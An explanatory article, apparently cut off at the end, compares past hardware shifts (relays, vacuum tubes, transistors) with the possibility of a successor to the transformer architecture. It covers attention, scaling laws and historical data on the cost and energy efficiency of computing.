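# Paradigm shifts in computing hardware and whether a successor to the transformer could bring a comparable leap in AI capability

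## Background: chips, neural networks and what counts as a leap

Nearly all large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use a neural network design called the transformer. Researchers at Google published it in 2017, and within a few years it had displaced the LSTM, an older design that processes text one word at a time. In February 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told students that he expected someone to find a new design that would improve on the transformer as much as the transformer had improved on the LSTM. Computer hardware has gone through similar changes. Engineers replaced relays with vacuum tubes and then vacuum tubes with transistors, and computers became enormously more powerful in the process. Whether neural networks have a comparable leap ahead of them is still unknown, and depends a good deal on what counts as a leap.

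Altman was speaking to more than 1,000 people at TreeHacks, a student-run programming contest at Stanford University. The Stanford Daily's *12th annual TreeHacks awards $500,000 in prizes* (2026) places the talk at the opening ceremony on Friday night, 13 February, and the contest started at 9:30 that evening. The same newspaper's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026) puts it on Saturday evening, which is probably a mistake. "I bet there is another new architecture to find," Altman said, and he compared the gain he had in mind with that of transformers over LSTMs. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus transcribed the quoted sentence from a video in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, and Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* quotes it with trivial differences.

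Marcus, a veteran critic of large language models, took the remark as an admission that making transformers bigger will not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or exceeds people in every area. That reading doesn't fit the rest of the talk well. According to The Stanford Daily, Altman told the same students that anyone then in the second year of a degree would "graduate into a world with AGI in it". He was therefore predicting AGI within about two years, which doesn't obviously require a new architecture. Later in 2026, back at Stanford, he called betting against the scaling of language models "quite misguided", according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*. So he seems to be betting on an extra gain on top of a method he believes is working. In the quoted remark, he doesn't name a candidate design or say what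 would improve.

### Switches and logic

A digital computer is a very large arrangement of switches that control other switches. In a relay, current through a coil creates a magnetic field, which pulls a metal contact open or shut. In a vacuum tube, a hot electrode gives off electrons inside an airless glass bulb, and the voltage on a wire grid in their path lets them through or holds them back. In a transistor, a small electrical signal controls the current through a piece of semiconductor, usually silicon, so the switch needs no moving parts or hot electrode.

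When two switches sit one after the other on a wire, current flows only if both are on, which is the logical operation AND. When they sit side by side, current flows if at least one is on, which is OR. A switch that drains the output wire whenever its input is on gives NOT. With these operations, engineers can build a circuit for any rule that turns a fixed number of ones and zeros into other ones and zeros. For instance, when adding two binary digits A and B, the carry digit is A AND B, and the sum digit is (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B). A row of such adders handles long numbers, and switches connected in a loop, where each holds the next one on or off, make a memory cell.

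None of this depends on the kind of switch. An adder made of relays and an adder made of transistors produce the same sums. A new switch changes a computer's speed, power use, size, cost and reliability. Those changes have mattered immensely, and they determine how much computing people can afford. The analogy with neural networks is a little loose here, because two network designs with the same number of adjustable parts do not in general compute the same functions.

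### Parameters, tokens and loss

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Its architecture, which is fixed before training, determines which numbers are multiplied together and in what order. Training sets the values of the parameters.

A language model takes in text cut into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. The network converts each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and then computes a probability for every token that could come next. The loss for one prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. Training is meant to lower the average loss over a large body of text. The training program measures the loss on a batch of text, calculates which direction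 to move each parameter to reduce it, moves every parameter slightly that way, and repeats.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training a model takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb for transformers is six operations per parameter per token, so a model with a billion parameters that trains on 20 billion tokens uses about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

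### How an LSTM reads a sentence

In the sentence "The keys that the porter left on the desk were rusty", seven words separate "keys" from "were", and none of them shows that the subject is plural. To predict "were" rather than "was", a model must remember that "keys" is plural.

A recurrent network does this with a memory of fixed size, a vector that it updates at each token. The new memory is a function of the previous memory and the current token. In simple versions each update tends to overwrite what was there before. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the LSTM (long short-term memory), which they published in 1997, to prevent that. Its update has the form

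$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

where $c_t$ is the memory after token $t$, $g_t$ is new content, $h_t$ is the output at that step, and the symbol ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The vectors $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ are gates. Their entries lie between 0 and 1, and the network computes them afresh at each step from the current token and the previous output. The gate $f_t$ sets how much of each old entry stays, $i_t$ how much new content enters, and $o_t$ how much of the memory shows in the output.

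Suppose one entry of the memory stands for "the subject is plural". If its gate $f_t$ is 0.9 at each of the seven words after "keys", 48% of the signal is left when the verb is due, compared with 93% if the gate is 0.99. Training has to find parameters that keep this gate near 1 until the verb arrives. But the memory has the same number of entries after ten words as after ten thousand, so the network must discard most of what it reads in a long text.

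A second drawback, which turned out to matter at least as much, is that a recurrent network has to process the words of a text in order, even on a chip that can do thousands of multiplications at once. Its memory after word nine, for example, depends on its memory after word eight. In *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues called this the fundamental constraint of recurrent models.

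### How a transformer reads it

A transformer has no running memory. It keeps a vector for every token and lets each position draw directly on the others through attention. From each token's vector the network computes three further vectors by multiplying it with learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another token's key decides how much of the second token's value flows to the first. With the queries stacked as the rows of a matrix $Q$, the keys as $K$ and the values as $V$, the whole operation is

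$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in each query and key.

The three-token text "The dog barked" illustrates the arithmetic. Let $d$ be 4, and let the query of "barked" be (2, 0, 1, 1). This query and the keys and values below are made up; a real model computes them using matrices learned in training.

| Token | Key | Query times key | Divided by √4 | Weight | Value |
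|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (1, 0) |
| dog | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (0, 1) |
| barked | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (1, 1) |

The third column gives the sum of the products of matching entries in the query and the key. For "dog", this is 2 × 2 plus three zeros, or 4. The softmax turns the scaled scores into weights that sum to 1. It raises *e* to the power of each score, giving 1, 7.39 and 2.72, then divides each result by their total, 11.11. The output for "barked" is 0.09 times the first value plus 0.67 times the second plus 0.24 times the third, or (0.33, 0.91). About two thirds of the weight falls on "dog", the verb's subject. In the sentence about the porter, "desk" could draw on "keys" in the same way, in one operation, however many words stood between them.

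The division by √d keeps training stable. Vaswani and colleagues point out that if the entries of queries and keys are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product of a query and a key has variance $d$. Their model used 64 entries per query, so without the division typical scores would have been around 8 in size. At that size the softmax puts almost all the weight on one token, and small changes to the parameters hardly alter the result, so training gets very little information about how to adjust them. Dividing by 8 brings the scores back to around 1. Even in the toy example, leaving out the division would raise the weight on "dog" from 67% to 87%.

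A language model must predict each token from the earlier ones, so it masks the later ones. It does this by setting their scores to minus infinity, which makes their weights exactly zero. The token "dog" can therefore draw on "The" and itself, while "The" can draw only on itself.

A complete transformer has a few more parts. Vaswani and colleagues ran eight attention operations in parallel in each layer, each with its own matrices, because a single weighted average blurs together whatever it mixes. After attention, each position's vector passes separately through a small conventional network. The original model was a translation system with two halves, an encoder and a decoder, and it repeated this pair of steps six times in each. Most later language models keep only the decoder. Attention by itself ignores word order, since shuffling the earlier tokens leaves the weighted sum unchanged,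 so Vaswani and colleagues added a pattern of numbers to each token's vector to mark its place.

### What attention saves and what it costs

During training, the whole text is available from the start, so a transformer can compute all the queries, keys and values in a layer with a few large matrix multiplications, and no position has to wait for another in the same layer. For a text of $n$ tokens, a recurrent layer needs about $n$ sequential steps, while an attention layer needs a constant number. This is why transformers made such good use of graphics processors, which have thousands of small arithmetic units that work simultaneously.

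Attention's drawback is that it compares every token with itself and every earlier token. Three tokens make 6 pairs, a thousand make 500,500, and two thousand make just over two million, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the work. Vaswani and colleagues estimate that an attention layer takes on the order of $n^2 d$ operations and a recurrent layer $n d^2$, where $n$ is the number of tokens and $d$ is now the width of the token vectors, 512 in their smaller model. At that width, leaving constants aside, attention does about a tenth as much work as recurrence on a sentence of 50 tokens and nearly two hundred times as much on a document of 100,000. This was an easy trade to accept in 2017, when the texts were sentences for translation. It is much less clearly a good one for a model that has to work through an entire code base, and most proposals to replace attention start from this problem.

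A transformer can process tokens in parallel only when the text already exists. When it generates text, it produces one token at a time, and the program has to store the keys and values of all earlier tokens. That store grows with every token, while a recurrent network's memory stays the same size. The parallel design also limits how many successive steps a transformer can apply to a token before it gives an answer. That limit depends on the number of layers and does not increase when the text gets longer.

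### Scaling laws and compute-equivalent gains

As researchers train larger models on more text, the loss falls along a smooth curve. A scaling law is a formula for that curve. In its simplest form it is

$$L(C) = E + a\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ is training compute, $E$ is a floor that comes from the unpredictability of language, and $a$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to experiments. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found an exponent α of 0.093 for small modern transformers. With that exponent, ten times the compute removes about 19% of the loss above the floor, and halving it takes some 1,700 times the compute. Progress by scale alone is dependable and very expensive, which is what makes a better design attractive.

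To compare two designs, researchers ask how much compute the new one saves. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a method cuts the compute needed to reach the same loss. Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a function $f(C)$: the new design with compute $C/f(C)$ matches the old design with compute $C$. If the old design follows the curve $aC^{-\alpha}$ above the floor and the new one follows $bC^{-\beta}$, setting the two losses equal and solving gives

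$$f(C) = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\beta} C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}$$

If the exponents are equal, $C$ drops out and the gain is the same factor at every scale. If the new design has the larger exponent, the gain grows with compute, without limit as long as both curves hold. For example, with made-up exponents of 0.08 and 0.10, each hundredfold increase in compute would multiply the gain by 2.5.

### Three things a leap can mean

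The mildest sense of "leap" is a scale-invariant gain, meaning that models of any size get the same results with, say, a tenth of the compute. Such a gain is worth a great deal of money, but it changes the course of AI more modestly because developers were buying more compute anyway. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the compute behind notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a one-off tenfold gain equals about twenty months of ordinary growth.

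A scale-dependent gain is more consequential because it grows with compute, so the best-funded developers benefit most. The step from LSTMs to transformers seems to have been of this kind. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the gain was about eightfold at very small scale and 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017. They conclude that a successor with a better exponent can look unremarkable in a small experiment, or even worse than the design it would replace, and show its advantage only in runs that few groups can afford.

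In the strongest sense, a leap is a new ability, meaning that the new design can do a task at which the old one fails at any scale anyone could afford. The standard candidate is state tracking, such as following a ball under one of five cups through a long written list of swaps. Each swap depends on the result of the one before, so a network with a fixed number of layers may run out of steps before it reaches the end of the list. A recurrent network can in principle update its memory once per swap. But a transformer that writes out the ball's position after each swap, in a chain of thought, gets extra steps from the text it produces, so a failure without written steps does not establish a failure with them. If the old design's costs rise steeply enough with the length of the list, a gain that depends on scale becomes, for practical purposes, a new ability.

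Loss is a poor way to detect new abilities. If one token in 10,000 depends on tracking a long series of changes, and a new architecture cuts the loss on those tokens from 5 to zero, the average loss falls by only 0.0005, which would be easy to miss in most experiments. Loss can also improve a lot without any new ability, because the model has only become better at guessing common words.

Evidence about a possible successor therefore has to be judged against each of these senses separately. A proof that some class of networks cannot follow a list of swaps is evidence about new abilities but not about cost. Small training runs that all end at a similar loss are evidence against a large scale-invariant gain, but they barely change the likelihood of the other two possibilities. Altman's comparison with the LSTM is consistent with any of the three.

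### Paradigms in hardware, architecture and training

People in the field call many kinds of change a new paradigm. In hardware, "paradigm" usually means the physical device that does the switching, so relays, tubes and transistors are successive paradigms. In neural networks, it can mean the architecture, such as the LSTM or the transformer. It can also mean the training method, which was the most prominent kind of change in the 2020s.

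Until about 2024, developers put most of their effort into pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. They then added large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO says merging LLM scaling and reasoning may bring "new scientific knowledge"* (2025) reported that in February 2025 Altman called pre-training the "old world" and described the new models as "an incredible new compute efficiency gain". Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift improved models as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have, though the resulting models cost much more to run. Reinforcement learning doesn't require a new architecture, so a leap in ability after 2024 is not by itself evidence that anyone has improved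 on the transformer.

Critics of current language models divide along the same line. Some think the network's structure prevents it from representing the world as people do, and others blame how developers train it, as the AI news publication Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* explains. Only the critics who blame the structure are predicting a new architecture.

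Hardware, architecture and training method can each change without the others, but they affect one another. Of two well-known forms of attention with similar theoretical complexity, Vaswani and colleagues chose the one that multiplies queries by keys, because it could use highly optimised matrix multiplication code and was much faster in practice. Part of the transformer's advantage over the LSTM therefore came from how well it suited the chips of 2017, and the comparison could have come out differently on other chips.

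## How large the hardware leaps were

According to measurements by economists and engineers, the trend in the cost of computing changed in the mid-1940s, when electronic machines arrived, then stayed roughly the same while transistors replaced tubes. The energy used per computation, however, fell sharply with the transistor. These figures only partly support the usual account in comparisons with neural networks, that computers leapt ahead when engineers found a better switch.

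### What a computation cost

The economist William Nordhaus compiled the most detailed long record of computing costs in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), which covers the prices and performance of 253 devices. He sorted them into seven stages: manual arithmetic, mechanical calculators, electromechanical calculators, relays (1939 to 1944 in his sample), vacuum tubes (1942 to 1961), transistors (1956 to 1979) and microprocessors (from 1971). The last stage kept the transistor as the switch but changed how transistors were made and packed, putting a whole processor on one chip.

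To compare clerks with desktop computers, Nordhaus measured computing power relative to a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply two in 80 seconds. For adding machines, he used the time an addition takes, and if a machine couldn't multiply, he assumed that its operator added repeatedly. For computers up to about 1975, he used a formula that combines memory, word length, calculation time and input-output time, and for later ones he used standard sets of test programs. He calculated cost by spreading each machine's price over its working life, assuming 2,000 hours of use a year, and adding running costs.

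An index chained together from such different tests could accumulate large errors over a century. To check, Nordhaus had a colleague run a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a Dell computer. Measured directly, the Dell was 470 billion times as powerful as a person with a pencil. The chained index gave a close figure, 410 billion.

The early data are much weaker. Nordhaus found figures for 32 technologies from before 1940 but considered only 12 of them reasonably reliable, and estimates for the same machine differed by up to a factor of three. A factor of three is small beside the total gain in speed, which was about two-trillion-fold, but it matters a good deal for the years before the Second World War, when the best machines were only 10 to 100 times as fast as manual calculation.

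### A break in 1945 and none in 1955

To find out when progress sped up, Nordhaus fitted a bent line to the logarithm of cost. The line can change slope in 1945 and every ten years after that, but it has no gaps:

$$\ln P(t) = a + b_0 t + \sum_{k} b_k \max(0,\; t-k), \qquad k = 1945, 1955, \dots, 1995$$

$P(t)$ is the inflation-adjusted cost of a unit of computing power in year $t$, $b_0$ is the slope before 1945, and each $b_k$ is the change in slope in year $k$. A negative $b_k$ means costs began to fall faster. The t-statistic is a coefficient divided by its standard error, and values beyond about ±2 are unlikely to be due to chance.

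| Starting in | Change of slope | Standard error | t-statistic | Fall in cost per year from then on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before 1945) | – | – | – | 0.6% |
| 1945 | −0.445 | 0.065 | −6.8 | 45.1% |
| 1955 | 0.026 | 0.108 | 0.24 | 42.5% |
| 1965 | 0.062 | 0.098 | 0.63 | 36.3% |
| 1975 | 0.147 | 0.078 | 1.9 | 21.6% |
| 1985 | −0.527 | 0.083 | −6.3 | 74.3% |
| 1995 | 0.135 | 0.114 | 1.2 | 60.8% |

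The percentages are logarithmic rates, as are all of Nordhaus's growth figures below. A logarithmic fall of 45% a year halves the cost about every 18 months.

The cost of computing barely changed before 1945. It then began to halve every eighteen months, and kept falling at almost the same pace after 1955, as transistors were coming into use. Nordhaus's figures for speed follow a similar pattern, with computer power growing 47% a year from the typical machine of the 1940s to that of the 1950s, and 44% a year from the 1950s to the 1960s.

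The null result for 1955 is weaker than it looks, though. With a standard error of 0.108, the true change could lie anywhere between costs falling 19 percentage points a year faster and 24 points slower. The regression also fits a line without gaps, so a sudden drop in costs would appear only as a steeper decline. If the transistor had cut costs fivefold, once, that would add about 16 points a year to the rate of decline over the decade to 1965, which is within the margin of error. The regression therefore rules out a large and lasting acceleration like the one in 1945, but not a one-time severalfold gain.

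The 1945 break is large and clear, but it is hard to credit to the vacuum tube alone. Nordhaus estimated 1944 as the most likely year but could not distinguish it from the years around it, and relays, tubes, stored programs and better software all came into computing around then. Between the machines of 1900 to 1939 and those of the 1940s, computer power grew 19% a year, while the cost of a computation fell only 5% a year. The first electronic machines were fast but extremely expensive, and the big savings came in the following decade.

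The other sharp acceleration, in 1985, did not involve a new type of switch. Nordhaus notes that the enormous gains of the three decades before he wrote took place within one technology, stored-program computers with microprocessors descended from a single 1971 Intel chip. He could not explain the slower progress of the 1960s and 1970s.

Other data sets show a similar pace. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compares several and finds a tenfold gain every five to eight years since the 1940s, depending on the measure, and small, ambiguous growth before that. Much of the data comes from one collection by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which Nordhaus also used, so these are not independent confirmations.

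### Energy per computation

In *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing*, Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2011) tracked the energy efficiency of computing, as Nordhaus had tracked its cost. They divided the number of computations each computer could do in an hour at full load by the kilowatt-hours it used in that hour. Most of the speed figures are Nordhaus's own, so an error in them would affect both series.

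ENIAC, the electronic computer that the US War Department announced in February 1946, was about a thousand times as fast as earlier relay machines. From ENIAC to 2009, computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years. During the tube era, up to 1958, they doubled every 1.35 years, slightly faster than for later personal computers. Designers had strong reasons to save power because heat made tubes unreliable. Smaller tubes and lower currents also made machines both faster and more efficient. In MIT Technology Review's *A New and Improved Moore's Law* (2011), Koomey said that rising efficiency is a basic characteristic of any information technology that uses electrons for switching.

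Efficiency rose faster still during the change to transistors, then more slowly while computers used individually packaged transistors. From 1959 to 1961, when tube and transistor machines were on the market together, the most efficient computers did about a hundred times as many computations per kilowatt-hour as the least efficient. According to the fuller report, Koomey, Berard and colleagues' *Assessing Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computation over Time* (2009), a transistor logic gate used about a tenth of the power of a tube one. The rest of the spread must come from differences in speed and design.

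The comparison of eras rests on few machines. The tube-era rate comes from ten computers, and its 95% confidence interval corresponds to doubling times between 0.9 and 2.4 years. For the 19 machines of 1958 to 1963, the fitted trend accounts for only a fifth of the variation. This is too little evidence to conclude that tube computers improved faster than later ones, but they improved about as fast, which is itself surprising.

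### One computer, two kinds of switch

IBM's 709, a large scientific computer, used tubes. Its successor, the 7090, used transistors and could run most of the 709's programs. IBM's customer bulletin *7090 Data Processing System* (1959) lists addition times of 24 microseconds for the 709 and 4.8 for the 7090, and division times of 240 and 33.6, so the 7090 was five to seven times as fast. It also needed up to 70% less power and air conditioning, and cost less to install and run. These are the manufacturer's claims, but CERN's *Just add "0"*, an account of the 7090 that the physics laboratory installed in 1963, gives a similar figure of about four times the 709's computing power.

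The two machines help explain why the transistor stands out in energy efficiency but not in cost. Higher speed and lower power draw both improved energy efficiency. Running five times as fast on 30% of the power gives about 17 times as many computations per kilowatt-hour. The cost of a computation fell mainly because of the higher speed, since customers were paying mostly for the machine.

By a rough estimate, electricity added little to the cost of running a 709. The average machine rented for $55,200 a month, according to a 1961 survey that brian (2010) quotes on a mailing list about old computers. If the machine and its cooling drew 400 kilowatts around the clock, at an assumed two cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity came to about $5,800 a month. Using 70% less electricity would save only about 7% of the rent, but it would more than triple the computing done per unit of energy.

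Both trends were also already steep. At the rate Nordhaus gives for the decade after 1955, costs fell fivefold in less than four years anyway. Buyers also switched gradually. Tube machines appear in his sample until 1961, five years after the first transistor machine, so even a sudden improvement in the device affected the average slowly.

### Jumps measured in years

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, wanted to know how often technologies of any kind make sudden jumps. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, summarised its study of 37 technological trends (her own summary and the project's main page count 38). Ten events each put at least one measure more than a century ahead of its earlier trend:

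- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship Great Eastern
- the first transatlantic telegraph cable
- the second transatlantic telegraph cable
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the Paris Gun, a German long-range gun of the First World War
- the George Washington Bridge
- nuclear weapons
- the first intercontinental ballistic missile
- a superconductor that works above 90 kelvin

The researchers measured each jump by how many years of progress it delivered at once. They calculated the average rate of progress up to the previous record, worked out how long it would have taken to reach the new record at that rate, and subtracted the time that had actually passed. They counted a jump of ten years or more as a discontinuity and one of a hundred years or more as a large discontinuity. They called a discontinuity robust if a researcher judged the earlier trend clear enough to make the departure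 from it unmistakable.

The bridge makes a good example. Korzekwa (2020), in *Description vs simulated prediction*, gives the longest suspension span as 176 metres in 1826 and 564 metres in 1929, an average gain of 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge beat the record by more than 500 metres:

$$\frac{500 \text{ m}}{3.8 \text{ m per year}} - 2 \text{ years} \approx 130 \text{ years}$$

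How many years ahead of trend a leap was depends heavily on the shape of the earlier trend. If bridge spans had been growing by a constant percentage, about 1.1% a year, the same bridge would be only about 54 years ahead. The estimate for the ship Great Eastern varies even more. Grace puts it about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend, but 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one.

Of the 38 trends, 12 (32%) had at least one large and robust discontinuity. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how the team collected about ninety suggestions of possibly discontinuous technologies through social media, a bounty and searches for abrupt-looking graphs, then picked measures that seemed likely to contain a jump and had usable data. Because of this selection, the 32% should not be used as the chance that some other technology will jump, and *Discontinuous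 progress investigation* (2015) treats its frequencies as a loose upper bound.

In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by starting with 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. He judged that 12 of them, or 24%, had a big discontinuity, and guessed that about four would count as large and robust by AI Impacts' standards. His sample is fairer, but he relied mostly on each technology's encyclopedia entry, so his judgements are looser. He counted the transistor as a discontinuity because it was a better device than the vacuum tube. That doesn't contradict Nordhaus, who measured the cost of whole computers.

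None of the 21 case studies at AI Impacts deals with computing hardware, but two deal with AI. The rating of the best chess program never jumped by ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018. Accuracy in an image recognition contest also made no jump of that size when the neural network AlexNet entered in 2012, although only two years of earlier results were available for comparison.

The transistor would not have qualified as a discontinuity if AI Impacts had included the cost of computing. At 42.5% a year, ten years of progress is a factor of 70 and a century is a factor of about three billion billion, which no single invention could deliver. The step from the IBM 709 to the 7090 equalled about four years of progress at that rate, and IBM announced the two machines a year apart. Electronics would have qualified easily, at least on speed. Computer power had grown 2.4% a year between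 the late nineteenth century and the period 1900 to 1939, and at that rate ENIAC's thousandfold advantage over relay machines equals nearly 290 years of progress.

Grace found that discontinuities were far more common in single product features, such as the size of a ship, than in other measures. The 16 product features averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 measures. Computing seems to fit this pattern, with a jump in energy efficiency but none in overall cost. She also found that in 14 of the 15 trends with sharp changes in the rate of progress, those changes came with a discontinuity. The arrival of electronics looks like one of these cases, but the transistor doesn't, because energy efficiency jumped and then improved more slowly.

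### What a smooth curve can hide

A straight line fitted to the logarithm of Koomey's efficiency figures from 1946 to 2009 accounts for 98% of the variation, but progress had already slowed before the data ended. In *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, Koomey reports that when he re-examined the same data, he found that the doubling time had lengthened to 2.6 years after 2000. At that rate, efficiency grows 14-fold in a decade, compared with 83-fold at the earlier rate. He attributes the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling, the rule that transistors use proportionately less power as they shrink. Koomey's *Our analysis of supercomputer efficiency over time* gives a doubling time of 2.1 years for supercomputers between 2009 and 2019, so they did not return to the old pace either.

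The smooth fall in costs is also weak evidence of what would have happened without the new technology, because Nordhaus could include only machines that people built. If tube computers were close to their limits by 1960, the transistor kept costs falling by more than 40% a year, and the lack of a break in the trend reflects its importance, but if tubes could have kept improving for another decade, the transistor mattered less. The cost data can't distinguish between these cases. Similarly, a new architecture for language models might be what keeps the loss falling along its usual curve, and nobody could tell from the curve.

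New uses are even harder to see in an average. Nordhaus points out that a benchmark contains only tasks that the computers of its day can do. The one he used for the early 2000s includes particle physics simulations that nobody would have thought to put in a test in 1966. Gradual progress can also produce a change that looks sudden when it crosses a threshold. Computations per kilowatt-hour rose steadily for decades, and eventually a battery could run a useful computer. Grace describes the same pattern in aviation. Aeroplanes gained speed and range gradually from 1903, but the speed record for crossing the Atlantic roughly quadrupled in 1919, when an aeroplane could finally fly the whole distance.

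A measure of computing performance can leave out the hardware that later matters most. A few of the newer machines in Koomey's sample had powerful graphics processors. He and his colleagues included the electricity these chips used but assumed they added nothing to performance, since people then rarely used them for general computing. Transformers would later depend on chips of this kind.

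## What made the change from tubes to transistors possible

Tubes were hard to use in very large numbers, and transistors could replace them in computers of much the same design. Manufacturers then found a production method for transistors that they could keep improving for decades. In the meantime, hearing-aid makers, the telephone system and the military bought transistors even though they were still expensive and fragile. Josephson junctions and gallium arsenide chips later switched faster than silicon, but they lacked some of these advantages, and neither replaced it in computers.

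### The limits of tubes

Engineers knew that tubes burned out quickly, so before ENIAC nobody tried to build a machine that depended on hundreds of them, according to University of Pennsylvania's *Proof that large vacuum-tube devices would work*. The worry comes down to a division. If a tube runs for an average time $T$ between random failures, and a machine stops whenever any of its $N$ tubes fails, then

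$$T_{\text{machine}} = \frac{T}{N}$$

ENIAC had 17,468 tubes, and a single failure stopped it, as AMEDD's *Electronic Numerical Integrator and Computer*, a US Army training text, explains. Computer History Museum's *ENIAC tube change* puts the losses at roughly one tube every day or two. Multiplying back gives one failure per tube in 48 to 96 years of running, which is remarkably good for a part with such a bad reputation. (This is a failure rate in the middle of a tube's life. A tube would wear out long before that.)

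J. Presper Eckert, one of ENIAC's two chief designers, made its tubes more reliable through careful engineering. The University of Pennsylvania's *J. Presper Eckert* explains that tubes usually fail either early or late, so Eckert installed only tubes that had already run for a while. He ran them at about a quarter of their normal voltage to keep them cool. He also built the machine from swappable units, and technicians eventually cut repair time to 15 minutes.

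Tube failures limited the size of computers, although the limit was much higher than people thought in 1943. A machine with a million tubes of ENIAC's quality would have failed every 25 to 50 minutes, and if each repair took 15 minutes, it would have been out of service for a good part of the day. It would also have produced more heat and needed more space than ENIAC, which already filled 2,800 square feet. More careful use of tubes could not have produced a machine with the billions of switches in a modern chip.

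### From germanium to the integrated circuit

The idea of a transistor is much older than the first working one. Julius Lilienfeld patented several designs from 1925, but Invention & Technology finds no sign that he ever built one, and the germanium and silicon crystals of the time were too poor for it to have worked well. Wartime research produced better crystals. In 1945 William Shockley began organising a group at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company, whose aims included replacing the telephone system's unreliable tubes and mechanical switches. According to the Computer History Museum's *1947*, Shockley's first design failed, and his colleague John Bardeen suggested that electrons on the crystal's surface were blocking the electric field from entering it. Bardeen and Walter Brattain studied the surface for more than a year, and on 16 December 1947 they had a device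 that amplified a signal up to 100 times.

The first transistor was crude. Brattain glued gold foil to a plastic wedge and slit the foil at the tip with a razor blade, leaving two contacts about a paper's width apart. A spring pressed them onto a piece of germanium. In the Computer History Museum's *The Surface State Job*, he recalled that it amplified if he "wiggled it just right". *Echoes of the Past* (Kaufman, Kesler and colleagues, 2023) describes building replicas for the transistor's 75th anniversary, which involved rediscovering how to form the contacts. IEEE Spectrum's *How the First Transistor Worked* suggests that even the inventors missed some details of how it worked. Two German physicists near Paris, Herbert Mataré and Heinrich Welker, independently built a similar amplifier. Both groups succeeded soon after they could get good germanium, which suggests that the lack of it had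 been the main obstacle.

Shockley devised a sturdier version, the junction transistor, in 1948. It has a thin layer of one type of semiconductor between two layers of another, and the current flows through the body of the crystal instead of depending on two delicate contacts. Bell Labs had good working examples by 1951. Germanium transistors work badly when hot, a serious drawback in a missile. In 1954 Texas Instruments began selling silicon transistors, which tolerate much higher temperatures.

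The decisive step was the planar process, which Jean Hoerni developed at Fairchild Semiconductor in 1959. A manufacturer grows a layer of silicon dioxide, an insulator, on a flat slice of silicon. Light shone through a mask marks a pattern, and chemicals etch windows in the oxide along it. Impurities enter the silicon through these windows and form the layers of the transistor, while the oxide protects the rest. Repeating these steps with other masks builds hundreds of transistors side by side.

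In 1958 Jack Kilby at Texas Instruments put several components into one piece of germanium, but he had to connect them with fine wires by hand. In 1959 Robert Noyce at Fairchild realised that metal strips laid over the oxide layer used in the planar process could connect the components. This gave manufacturers a practical integrated circuit, with all the components and connections made in the same series of steps. They could then double the number of components on a slice at little extra cost, as long as defects didn't ruin too many chips.

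Fairchild's Gordon Moore observed in 1965 that the number of components on the most economical chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the rate to every two years. According to Koomey and colleagues, making transistors smaller improved their speed, cost and power use together. They also cite the argument that Moore's law was partly self-fulfilling, because engineers used it to set their own pace.

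Hardly any of this could have been foreseen from the point-contact transistor of 1947. The planar process came twelve years later and used a different semiconductor and a different kind of transistor, so comparing a tube with a point-contact transistor in 1948 would have revealed very little about which one had a future.

### The first customers

Early transistors were expensive. Raytheon's CK722, the first that hobbyists could easily buy, cost $7.60 in 1953, several times as much as a common radio tube. By 1956 its price had fallen to 99 cents. Manufacturers needed customers during those years to learn how to make transistors cheaply.

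The early buyers cared about other things more than price. A hearing aid has to be small and run on a little battery, and an airborne computer has to be light. An IEEE Spectrum article, excerpted on the history site Bunk, lists hearing aids, telephone-routing equipment and Tradic, the first airborne digital computer, among the uses of point-contact transistors. These transistors stayed in production until 1966, partly because they were faster than the alternatives. Much of the money came from the Cold War, which the superpowers often waged through competition in electronics, according to the Computer History Museum's *Becoming Silicon Valley, 1945-1960*. In the 1960s, the guidance computers of the Minuteman II missile and the Apollo spacecraft used a large share of the first integrated circuits.

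### The IBM 709 and 7090, part by part

By the late 1950s transistors were good enough for a large computer, and IBM rebuilt its tube-based 709 with them as the 7090. The table combines IBM's own speed figures with price and parts data from the *IBM 709* and 7090 entries in a 1961 survey by the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories (BRL).

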